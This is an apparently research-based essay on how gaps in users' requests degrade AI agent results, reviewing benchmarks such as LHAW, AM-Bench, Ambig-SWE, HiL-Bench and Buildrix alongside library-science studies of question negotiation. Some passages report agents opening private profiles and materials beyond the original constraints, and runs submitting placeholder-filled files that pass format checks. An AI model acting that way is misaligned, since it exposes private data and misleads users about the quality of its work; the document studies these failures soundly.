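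Only four of those 15 submissions passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation or formatting errors. The reviewers estimated that repairing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time a developer had taken to do the whole job. The sample is small, and these projects have unusually high standards.

METR (2026) published a larger comparison in March, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this disagreement with past decisions, METR found that acceptance of the AI changes was still about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and that maintainers would have rejected roughly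 half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Acceptance also seemed to be rising more slowly than test scores, but METR considers the evidence weak because the result depended on which models it included.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a change after review. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be quite different today.

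Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audit found, partly because developers often write them to validate one particular change. But METR found that tests had rejected valid code for only 1 of the 27 issues in its sample, which suggests that the tests there were mostly too lenient.

### A preference for work that is easy to check

Developers have practical reasons to concentrate on tasks that can be tested automatically. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and a program can check millions of answers to maths or coding problems. Judging whether a strategy memo would help a particular director is slower and more expensive, and two judges may disagree.

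*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on testing by comparing 43 agent benchmarks with employment across 1,016 US occupations. A language model matched benchmark tasks to kinds of work, and human annotators agreed with about 90% of a sample of its matches. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. About 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%. The benchmarks also rarely tested interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs.

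Wang and colleagues think that benchmark designers have favoured work with simple instructions and easily verified results. That is plausible, but their data show only where the benchmarks are concentrated, not why, and do not show what developers train on in private. If training is skewed in the same way, models will have had the most practice on tasks with a settled definition of success, and relatively little on the management and legal work where that definition is often in dispute.

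### Whether these causes are shrinking

Rapid progress on long tasks suggests that some of these problems are becoming less serious. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. An agent could hardly finish week-long tasks if small uncorrected errors still ruined most long jobs.

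The exact time horizons are less certain than the direction of the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

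Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems hardly changes across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

The more important limit on this argument is that METR designed the tasks behind its earlier horizons to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Longer horizons on such tasks are strong evidence that agents are handling dependent steps better, but much weaker evidence about loosely structured work. METR's latest update included some tasks that rely on judgement, and the models did poorly on them. When the models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to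 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't show how fast models are improving at such work. Given the steady gains on METR's messier tasks up to 2025, the models are probably improving, but from a lower level.

Greater reliability also doesn't help an agent make choices that the user never explained. An agent that carries out every step without error can still guess wrong about what the user wanted, and if it works alone for the equivalent of a week, it can build much more on that guess before anyone sees the result.

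## What happens when information is taken out of a task

Researchers measure how often a gap in a request leads to a wrong result by removing or blurring part of a request that an agent can already handle, then scoring the result against the original request. The intent θ and the worth U of each output stay fixed while the request x changes. GDPval's shortened prompts left out several kinds of information at once, but later experiments have been more selective.

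### Deleting one or two details

In February 2026, Pu and colleagues at Scale AI published LHAW (Long-Horizon Augmented Workflows), a procedure for removing information from the tasks in almost any agent benchmark. A language model reads the full request and marks each short piece of information that it could remove. It then gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would go if the agent used the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. The two scores combine into a priority:

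priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If a checker requires an output file with a particular name, the name has a criticality of 1 and a guessability of 0, so its priority is 1. An equally critical input file has a priority of 0.5 if the agent could find it by listing the folder's contents.

The model next rewrites the request without one or two of the important pieces. In one office task, the agent has to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, and the request includes the exact colour code. The rewrite can omit the colour or replace it with "a specific shade of blue" or "an appropriate color". The published collection uses only the first method, deletion.

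Finally, agents attempt each rewritten request several times. A variant is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some attempts succeed and the results vary, and benign if the agent reliably succeeds. Pu and colleagues discard a variant if all the attempts reach the same answer and a judging model rates that answer correct for the shortened request. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists every user has correctly done a different task. This rule is reasonable for a benchmark, but a user who left out the age range by mistake would still get the wrong list.

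The final collection has 285 variants from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas, which tests whether agents can use tools from many services, gives the clearest results because each of its 100 variants comes from a different task. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on all 100 original tasks in at least one of three attempts, but on only 47 of the shortened ones. It succeeded on 78 when it could ask a simulated user, who knew the original request and answered only questions about what was missing. GPT-5.2 fell from 100 to 42, and recovered to 74 when it could ask questions. The table breaks down the results for Claude Opus 4.5.

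| Class of variant | Number of variants | Success with the full request | Success with details removed | Success when it could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 100% | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent | 30 | 100% | 73% | 77% |
| Benign | 20 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All | 100 | 100% | 47% | 78% |

Pu and colleagues chose this mix of 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign variants by sampling from the 666 they had generated. With 20 outcome-critical and 50 benign variants instead, the same success rates by class would give an overall score of about 70%, so the size of the drop depends partly on the mix. For TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, the sampling made the test less harsh by reducing the outcome-critical share from 68% of usable variants to 47%. Neither percentage measures how common such gaps are in real requests.

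The starting score of 100% also results from selection, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each succeeded at least once. New attempts at the full requests might have scored slightly lower. Counting the best of three attempts also favors the agent, because a manager who asks for a report usually gets only one version.

The classes depend on the agents as well as the requests. On variants of SWE-Bench Pro tasks classed as outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 45%. Some models may therefore be able to work out missing information from the surrounding code when others can't. These models are about a year old, and current ones may well be able to work out more.

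On SWE-Bench Pro, average success fell from 91% to 73% when information was removed, and rose to 79% when agents could ask questions. On TheAgentCompany, it fell from 66% to 30% and recovered only to 37%, although most models asked questions in a large share of their attempts, and GPT-5.2 did so in nearly all of them. Pu and colleagues suggest that ambiguity can lead to further failures once work is under way. That is plausible, but this benchmark's 85 variants all come from 13 tasks, which agents often failed to finish even with full instructions.

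Success also depended on how many details were missing and what type they were. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 60.5% of variants with one detail removed and 38.7% of those with two removed. When it could ask questions, it did slightly better with two details missing than with one, perhaps because the gaps were easier to notice. It succeeded on about 92% of variants missing context and 37% to 42% of those missing goals, inputs or constraints, though few variants were missing context.

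### Goals, context and constraints

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of gap on the same tasks. They adapted 48 tasks, such as preparing a sales report, arranging a meeting across time zones and setting permissions on a shared folder. Each task has a fully specified version and six others, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Their "context" includes the data and files to use, which Pu and colleagues count separately as inputs. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, making 20,160 runs.

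A program checks every run for completion and compliance. Completion means that the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means that it kept to the original constraints, whether or not its version of the request mentioned them. Success requires both. The last two columns of the table below cover the agent's questions, which received no reply in the experiment.

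| Information supplied | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success if answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
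| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Each kind of gap lowered success on at least 45 of the 48 tasks. In one of the simplest tasks, the full request tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal only says where the file is. A person who received that last message wouldn't know what to do with the file, so it is not surprising that agents completed so few tasks with no goal. The agents that succeeded presumably found clues in the files or the available tools.

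When the context was unclear, agents used about 62% more tokens than with full information and succeeded less than a third as often. Huang and colleagues think the agents may have used the extra tokens to find and compare possible data sources. In some tasks, however, the ambiguous version left out more than one piece of information. The full sales request names the source to use and includes a filled-in example of the summary. The ambiguous version has neither, so the agent also loses help with the format.

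Agents also became less consistent. With full information, they succeeded at least once in three runs 85.0% of the time and in all three runs 67.0% of the time. With an ambiguous goal, those figures fell to 39.7% and 10.8%. This is roughly what one would expect if agents interpreted the same request differently from run to run.

In all three areas, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. Pu and colleagues found the opposite when they rewrote the office tasks in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6% of requests with a detail deleted but only 19.2% of those with vague wording in its place. They suggest that a phrase such as "the file" leads agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, while an omission is easier to notice. The results may be compatible, because many of Huang and colleagues' ambiguous requests still give the agent useful clues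 to the right answer. The comparison on office tasks also used only one model and 13 original tasks.

### Why agents still finished without the constraints

Removing the constraints left completion almost unchanged, at 77.5%, because an agent does not need to know what is forbidden to produce the result. But every run that completed the task broke at least one of the original constraints, so none succeeded. The report or meeting invitation could look good, and the user would have to read the record of the agent's actions to discover the problem.

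Much of the zero is explained by how Huang and colleagues built these versions. In the meeting task, the full request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tools' descriptions warn that they expose private information and are not needed. The version without constraints omits the prohibition and the warnings, and also tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opens the packet is following its instructions, and a conscientious human assistant would probably open it too. The guidelines for writing the missing-constraint versions allowed such invitations in other tasks as well.

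The result is therefore good evidence that agents will use whatever tools they have if nothing tells them not to, but poor evidence about whether they can recognise a limit that a sensible person would infer. The versions with ambiguous constraints test this a little more directly. In the meeting task, the agent must not retrieve "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", and has to decide whether it needs the profile. Across all the tasks, agents kept to the original limits in 46.6% of these runs. However, the meeting task's tool descriptions present the restricted material as part of submitting the work, so some of the violations were understandable.

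The completion score has a similar weakness because it depends on the agent's steps as well as the result. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol prepared a web-traffic report that passed the checks on its content. The run still counted as incomplete because the agent had not first listed its tools and had opened a preview dashboard, though few users would reject a report for that reason.

### Questions without replies

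If an agent stopped to ask what the goal was, Huang and colleagues did not answer and normally recorded the task as incomplete. The scores for missing goals therefore understate how well the agents behaved, since asking was often the right response. To estimate how the agents would have done with answers, they replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the full version of the task. This raised estimated success with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, higher than the estimate for an ambiguous goal.

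These estimates assume that the user supplies all the missing information and that nothing the agent did before asking causes problems later. Even under these assumptions, most of the lost success is not recovered, because agents asked no questions in most runs. They asked least often when the constraints were unclear, which was the only case where they could usually finish without asking.

The harness strongly affected how often agents asked questions. On underspecified tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked a question in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness but only 3.0% in OpenClaw. A low rate in one harness is therefore weak evidence that a model can't recognise that information is missing. Some set-ups may also have discouraged questions. For instance, the Codex harness ran in a non-interactive mode.

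### Why the rankings changed

The models' rankings changed when information was removed from the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked first and second on the fully specified tasks, but fourth and fifth on average across the six versions with missing information. DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked first across those six versions, with an average of 24.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked last with full information and first when the goal was missing.

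The average order of the five models stays the same in the estimates that assume questions were answered, so unanswered questions don't explain the change. One likely reason is that the two kinds of task reward different abilities, and a model can be good at one kind and mediocre at the other. The agent has to carry out instructions accurately in both, but when the request is incomplete it also has to find clues and avoid tools that look relevant but aren't.

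The harness also affects success on underspecified tasks. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's success rate by 8.6 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. NanoBot had the lowest average of the four harnesses, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot had the highest success rate of the 20 model and harness combinations, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 4.9% in the same harness.

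Speed probably affected the models' ranking too, because every run was limited to five minutes. On the underspecified tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time before finishing in 17.5% of its runs, compared with 0.3% for V4 Flash. With a longer limit, the two might have been closer. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. When the constraints were ambiguous, V4 Flash's completion rate was 5.0 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but its success rate was 12.7 points lower because it broke the constraints more often.

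### Summaries of software problems

In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025) and its later version, *Ambig-SWE* (2026), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues shortened whole requests instead of removing single details. They used 500 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They told GPT-4o to summarise each issue so abstractly that a coding agent "would not be able to solve the issue". One summary describes a method that fails on a certain kind of input while a similar method works, without naming either method.

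The experiment compared three conditions. In the "full" condition, the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it. In the "hidden" condition, it received only a summary of the issue. In the "interaction" condition, it received the summary and had to question a simulated user who knew the rest. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method was failing, the simulated user named it.

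All six models in the later version resolved significantly more issues with interaction than with the summary alone, but significantly fewer than with the full issue. With interaction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached about 80% of their performance with the full issue, while the open models DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B reached 59% and 54%. Haiku had the largest relative gain over the summary alone, rising 74% from roughly 15% of issues resolved to 26.8%. Getting the information was not enough by itself, since Sonnet and Haiku obtained almost the same amount from the user by one measure, but Sonnet resolved 39.6% of the issues and Haiku only 26.8%.

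Part of the gain came from technical help, which has little to do with intent. The simulated user also knew which files needed changes, and the agent was not told this even in the full condition. Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 59.5% of issues when it obtained this information and 37.9% when it did not, though the issues in the two groups may have differed in difficulty. Many real users couldn't provide file locations.

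Vijayvargiya and colleagues separately tested whether models could tell a summary from a full issue. Each model received one or the other and could ask questions. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. With neutral instructions to ask about anything unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions for 44% of the summaries. When strongly encouraged to ask, it asked none for 18% of the summaries and asked unnecessarily for 3% of the full issues, for an overall accuracy of 89%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, when strongly encouraged, asked about nearly everything, including 93% of the full issues.

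The 89% probably overstates how well Claude Sonnet 4 would notice an ordinary gap. The summaries are much shorter and vaguer than the originals, so a model could do well just by reacting to their style. A long, detailed request that leaves out one important fact wouldn't have that cue. The test also counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed an agent that discovered the gap later.

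The newest models in the experiment date from 2025, and some later results are better. According to Vaughan (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 54.8% of underspecified issues from the same benchmark without interaction in an experiment called *Ask or Assume?*, and 61.2% when it could ask questions. With a second agent watching for missing information, it resolved 69.4%, close to the 70.4% it resolved when given the full issues. That would mean the model could use the missing information well, and mainly needed help noticing that it was missing.

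### Requirements that nobody could guess

A common objection to these experiments is that they penalise agents for missing details they had no way to know. If a request asks for "an appropriate color" and the checker accepts only one exact shade of blue, an agent can choose a tasteful colour and still fail. If a missing detail has ten equally likely values, no agent can guess it correctly more than 10% of the time on average. A low score then shows how much the detail mattered, but it is little evidence of poor judgement unless the agent could have inferred the detail, found it in the files or asked for it.

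Some coding benchmarks leave out necessary information by accident. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that many tasks in the original SWE-bench had several valid interpretations, while the tests covered only one. Experts reviewed 1,699 of the problems to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, but some faults remained. OpenAI's engineers later judged about a third of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the source of 100 of LHAW's variants, to be broken. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable, partly because some tests require the exact class names that the original developers chose. Pu and colleagues avoided the worst of these faults by keeping only tasks that each of their reference models had solved at least once.

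Memory can instead raise scores. Models have seen many SWE-bench Verified problems in training, so an agent may solve a summarised issue because it remembers the original. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe a run in which Qwen 3 Coder correctly solved a problem with two-digit years after seeing only a vague summary. It explored little of the code and relied on its knowledge of web standards, which they note could reflect its training. Successes like this make missing information look less harmful than it would be when an agent works with a company's private files.

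Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, dealt with the objection by designing tasks that models could rarely pass by guessing. People wrote three to five gaps or contradictions into each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task, for example, asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick. The researchers kept a task only if their reference models almost never passed it without asking, and if at least one model usually passed when it had all the answers. A failure therefore usually means that the agent didn't ask the right questions.

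Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On the programming tasks, no model passed more than 9.4%. Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6's questions addressed 11% of the gaps when it had only the text of the database requests, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases.

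These scores depend heavily on the number of gaps per task. If an agent finds each of four independent gaps 61% of the time, it finds all four in about 14% of its attempts. Its chance of finding all four at least once in three attempts is about 36%, close to Claude Opus 4.6's score. With only one gap per task, the same agent would score much higher.

These scores are hard to judge without knowing how people would do. None of the four experiments reports giving the shortened requests to professionals with the same files and the same chance to ask questions. METR's test with the unnamed report is a rare exception, but it involved only one task. A person who was told only where a file is would surely ask what to do with it, whereas agents asked in about a third of such runs. When the gap is subtler, such as which sales figures to use, people may also guess, and may often guess wrong.

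The experiments also don't show which details people leave out in practice. Pu and colleagues deliberately removed information that was important and hard to guess, which someone writing to a colleague would probably try to include. But some real requests contain as little detail as the artificial ones. One of the original issues that Vijayvargiya and colleagues reproduce asks for "ASCII printing for Singularity Functions" and gives no example of the desired output.

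## What professionals leave out of their requests

*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied gaps that people had left in their own requests, whereas GDPval's shortened prompts were cut down from full ones. It started with the first requests of engineers who work on buildings and measured how much better agents did once the engineers had filled the gaps.

### First requests from eight building projects

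Each contributor had already finished a real project, such as forecasting a building's occupancy a day ahead, modelling a heat pump or collecting weather data. Jiang and colleagues asked contributors for the input files and a full, clear description of the task, written as though a colleague would be doing it. The researchers kept this first request unchanged. A language model then rated each of seven dimensions of the request as clear, vague or missing, and questioned the contributor until all seven were clear. It used the answers to write a second, self-contained request.

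| Dimension | What a complete request settles |
|---|---|
| Objective | The goal and scope of the work |
| Inputs and resources | The data and files, with their contents, units and intended use |
| Environment and access | Software, versions, licences and computing resources |
| Reproducibility | Data periods, settings and whatever else someone would need to repeat the result |
| Deliverables | The output files, their formats and their contents |
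| Evaluation | The metrics, weights and passing thresholds behind a score from 0 to 100 |
| Retry policy | When the agent may try again, how often, and when it must stop |

None of the eight first requests was complete. The objective was clear in four of them, and every other dimension was vague or missing in all eight. Completeness is a demanding standard, since few people would give a colleague a retry policy or a marking scheme. But even the deliverables, which anyone doing the work would need to know, were unclear in every request. Seven of the eight tasks came from contributors who described themselves as builders of agents, so inexperience with AI doesn't explain the gaps.

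### What clarification changed

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the tasks, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Seven tasks had a separate first request, which gave 125 matched pairs of runs. The mean score rose from 27 with the first request to 75 with the clarified one, and the success rate rose from 5% to 76%. To succeed, a run had to deliver every required file and meet every passing threshold. The run with the clarified request scored higher in 93 pairs, the same in 20 and lower in 12.

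A language model read the record of each failed run and named one main cause. In the third version of each task, the contributor added advice on how to do the work.

| Main cause of failure | First request | Clarified request | Clarified request with expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear requirements | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty set-up, such as no network access | 15 | 11 | 15 |
| Mistake in execution | 0 | 9 | 15 |
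| Weak method | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Unfinished run | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| All failures | 120 of 126 runs | 30 of 143 runs | 45 of 142 runs |

In most of the 101 failures blamed on unclear requirements, the agent had done reasonable engineering work but delivered it in a form the scoring program couldn't check. Some runs produced one combined file instead of seven daily files, and others started a forecast at the wrong time. On the weather task, all nine runs by Claude models retrieved the correct data from the first request but failed because their files had no columns for the coordinates, which the request had not asked for.

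The gain varied between models, from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 62 for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Opus scored about 8 points lower than Haiku on the clarified requests, which explains only part of the difference in gains. Opus therefore seems to have scored about 20 points higher than Haiku on the first requests, perhaps because it inferred more of what the engineers wanted. This is weak evidence because there were so few tasks.

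### How far the result can be trusted

The clarified request gave agents the task along with the metrics, weights and thresholds used for scoring. The same scoring rules applied to runs in which agents saw only the first request. About 30% of the 361 questions put to contributors concerned the scoring. Jiang and colleagues did not test a request that clarified everything except the scoring, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from knowing what the engineer wanted and how much from knowing what the program would check.

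A file's score can differ considerably from its usefulness to an engineer. An engineer who received correct weather data without coordinates might add them in a minute, or not need them at all. Nine other runs on the same task produced useless files full of placeholder values, which passed the format checks and scored 50 out of 100. A success rate of 5% therefore probably understates how useful the agents' work on the first requests was. But some of the disclosed thresholds concerned engineering quality, which a person assigning the work would care about.

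The causes of failure are also uncertain, because the grader was a language model that could name only one cause per run. It found no execution mistakes on first requests and nine on clarified ones, but agents are unlikely to make fewer mistakes when the instructions are vaguer. On clarified requests, it attributed failures in 19 of 143 runs (13%) to the agent's own mistakes, methods or unfinished work. At that rate, about 17 of the 126 runs on first requests would have had such faults, but the grader identified them in only four. Perhaps a dozen of the 101 failures would therefore have happened even with clear requirements.

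Finally, the 125 pairs are repeated attempts at just seven tasks. If all the runs on a task fail for the same reason, as the nine Claude runs did on the weather data, they are better evidence about that one request than about requests in general. Five of the eight tasks also involved the operation and control of buildings. Still, every model improved by at least 33 points, so the first requests almost certainly held the agents back. It is much less certain how much a clearer request would help with ordinary office work, since a manager doesn't usually reject a whole report over a missing column.

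### Knowledge too familiar to mention

People leave some requirements unstated because they no longer notice them. An engineer who has only ever used weather files with coordinates may not think to ask for them. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, point out that people can know a task too well to turn it into instructions. They give the example of explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. Making the sandwich reminds a person of each step as they reach it. Someone who delegates a task to a model loses these reminders because the model does the work.

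Their term for the wider difficulty, the gulf of envisioning, extends an older account of how people use computers. Donald Norman had described a gulf of execution, in which people can't work out how to make a system do what they want, and a gulf of evaluation, in which they can't interpret what it did. The gulf of envisioning lies between a person's first intentions and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with them. Subramonyam and colleagues divide it into three gaps:

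- The capability gap is not knowing how to spell out the task. Cutting two pages to one, for example, involves many choices about what to keep, and a writer normally makes them while writing.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the request, given that small changes in wording can alter the output.
- The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect from the output. A person who has skipped the planning may have no clear idea of what the text should contain, and so can't easily judge whether it is any good.

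The intentionality gap causes the most trouble in professional work. A manager who drafts a quarterly report has to decide what the bank needs to know, and can then check the draft against that decision. If the manager asks an agent for the report without thinking about what the bank needs, a polished draft may look fine only because the manager has nothing to check it against.

Subramonyam and colleagues also recognise that a short prompt can be sensible, since planning may not be worth the effort when any adequate answer will do. Their account is a theory built from earlier work in psychology and an analysis of three interfaces, so it doesn't measure how common each gap is. The instruction gap may have narrowed since 2023 as models have become less sensitive to wording. But *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as an open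 problem, and argues that closing it will take both better interfaces and models that understand users better.

### Asking for what the system seems able to provide

People also adapt their requests to what they think they can get. In 1968 the librarian Robert Taylor described how this happens at a library's enquiry desk. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor interviewed librarians and information specialists, mostly about enquiries from engineers and scientists, and distinguished four levels of need:

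1. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably can't put into words.
2. The conscious need is a rambling mental description of the problem.
3. The formalised need is a clear statement of the question.
4. The compromised need is the question as the person presents it, recast to suit the files and books the library seems to have.

People who don't know the librarian well tend to begin with the compromised need, and may even name a particular item. In one of Taylor's examples, a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into research for a company's proposal on commercial aviation. In another, someone asked to verify the name of a place but needed information on rat repellents. Both opening requests were clear, so a librarian who simply fulfilled them would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

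A manager deciding whether to close a regional office might do the same with an agent, asking for last quarter's sales by region because a sales table seems like something an agent can produce. The table could be accurate and complete but omit the office's costs, which matter just as much to the decision. The wording of the request is unambiguous, and the manager could correctly fill in every heading in a standard brief.

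Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, gave a more fundamental reason why requests fall short. A person looks for information after noticing that their knowledge is inadequate for some problem, a condition the paper called an anomalous state of knowledge. They generally can't specify what information would fix this, because doing so would require the knowledge they lack. Search systems of the time nonetheless treated the request as a description of the ideal document and returned the closest match, so anything the user hadn't thought to mention counted for little.

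Belkin and colleagues interviewed 35 users of information systems about the problems behind their searches and mapped which ideas each person connected. They judged closest-match retrieval intuitively suitable for only two of the 35 people's problems. This was a small design study, and it concerned searching for documents. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet in a familiar format may know exactly what they want. The idea that people struggle to specify what they need applies best when they delegate work because they lack the expertise to do it. A shop owner who asks an agent for a lease agreement may not know that a lease can include a break clause, let alone whether to request one.

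For such cases, Belkin and colleagues recommended asking people to describe their problem instead of the information they want. The shop owner can't specify the clause, but can say that the business might have to close within two years.

### Requirements that appear with the draft

Other requirements don't exist yet when the person writes the request. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) offers a simple model of how they form, in which Iₜ is the set of requirements the user has in mind at turn t of a conversation. The first set, I₀, might contain only "a poem" and "includes an animal", while the last might contain "a haiku" and "includes a tabby cat". The user can state only what is already in Iₜ, so someone who wants a pet in the poem but hasn't yet thought of a cat can't answer the question "what type of pet?". If the AI system writes a draft with a cat, the user may recognise it as right, and the new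 requirement joins the set. A draft that touches none of the user's latent preferences leaves the set unchanged.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark for collaboration between users and agents, includes a similar idea in its tests, called "triggered preferences". These preferences form only when the agent shows the user relevant information, so the agent can't elicit them by asking directly. For instance, a traveller might start to care about a hotel's cancellation terms only after seeing two hotels with different terms.

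Both *DiscoverLLM* and *AcCoRD* assume this process in order to test models, so they don't show how often it occurs in people. Papers also disagree somewhat about what a draft does. In *DiscoverLLM*, the preference for a cat was already latent, and the draft revealed it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), which describes a system that helps people specify what their feeds should show, concludes that suggestions shape what people come to want.

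If drafts only reveal preferences, an agent should show drafts early and show as many as the user will tolerate. But if drafts also shape preferences, the first one may limit what the user goes on to consider. Subramonyam and colleagues warn of this effect, citing evidence that people fixate on an initial solution and make small improvements to it instead of looking for a better one. They expect people with the least developed intentions to be the most susceptible, but these people also have the most to gain from seeing a draft. Two or three contrasting outlines would probably be safer than one finished report, though they take longer to read.

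### Structured briefs and advice on method

A structured brief, which prompts the user for each kind of information, is the obvious remedy for forgotten details. Contributors to *Buildrix* took a median of 65 minutes and 16 rounds of questions to complete one, with times ranging from 18 to 133 minutes. The projects had taken the engineers between 8 and 160 hours, so 65 minutes is about 14% of the shortest and less than 1% of the longest. That is time well spent if the agent then does the work well, but it would make no sense for a memo that takes half an hour to write.

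The 65-minute figure could be too high for other work, because much of that time went on scoring rules, which needed a median of 12.5 additional rounds and which few users would have to write. It could also be too low, because the contributors had already finished their projects and knew what a good result looked like. Someone starting a new project would have to answer many of the questions before doing the work that reveals the answers.

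The seven dimensions also omit why the person wants the result, which Taylor's librarians considered critical. Taylor observed that people who can't define what they want can often explain why they need it. Asking "What will you use this for?" rather than asking about file formats would have uncovered the plan to close the regional office. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest interfaces that detect when a prompt lacks something the task normally requires, such as the audience of a text, and ask for it. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* adds that users should be able to mark an answer as tentative or "not sure". Otherwise, a form with compulsory fields could turn a guess into a firm instruction.

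When Jiang and colleagues added the contributors' advice on how to do the work, the mean score fell from 77 to 74 and the success rate from 79% to 68%. The score was higher with advice in 40 matched pairs, lower in 59 and the same in 43. If advice had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 59 to 40 would occur about 7% of the time, even before allowing for the small number of tasks. The results are therefore better evidence that advice didn't help on average than that it did harm.

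The heat-pump task suggests how advice can lead to a worse result. Of the 18 runs that received the contributor's workflow, 15 followed it step by step and scored 94.4, the same as the contributor. Eleven other runs checked the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, found that the pump behaved differently in cold weather, which the contributor's method had missed, and scored between 99.5 and 100. Like the reader who asked for *Aviation Week*, the contributor had specified a means to the goal.

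Jiang and colleagues suggest that expert knowledge helps when it defines requirements and checks, and can hurt when it prescribes a method. They call the finding preliminary, and the other evidence they cite is mixed. Written guidance for agents raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% in SkillsBench, but 92 of 98 pieces of guidance had no significant effect in SWE-Skills-Bench. A user should probably state what the result has to achieve and how to check it, and offer a method as a suggestion unless there is a reason to insist on it.

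### How human experts handle a vague brief

The librarians Taylor interviewed tried to establish the subject, the reason for the enquiry, the person's background, how the question related to the library's files, and what kind of answer would be acceptable. Before settling all of this, a librarian might break off for a brief search and return with a few items to ask whether they were roughly what the person meant. A librarian who had worked with someone before also knew how thorough an answer that person would want. One librarian thought that writing a question down made it no clearer, because writing provides no feedback.

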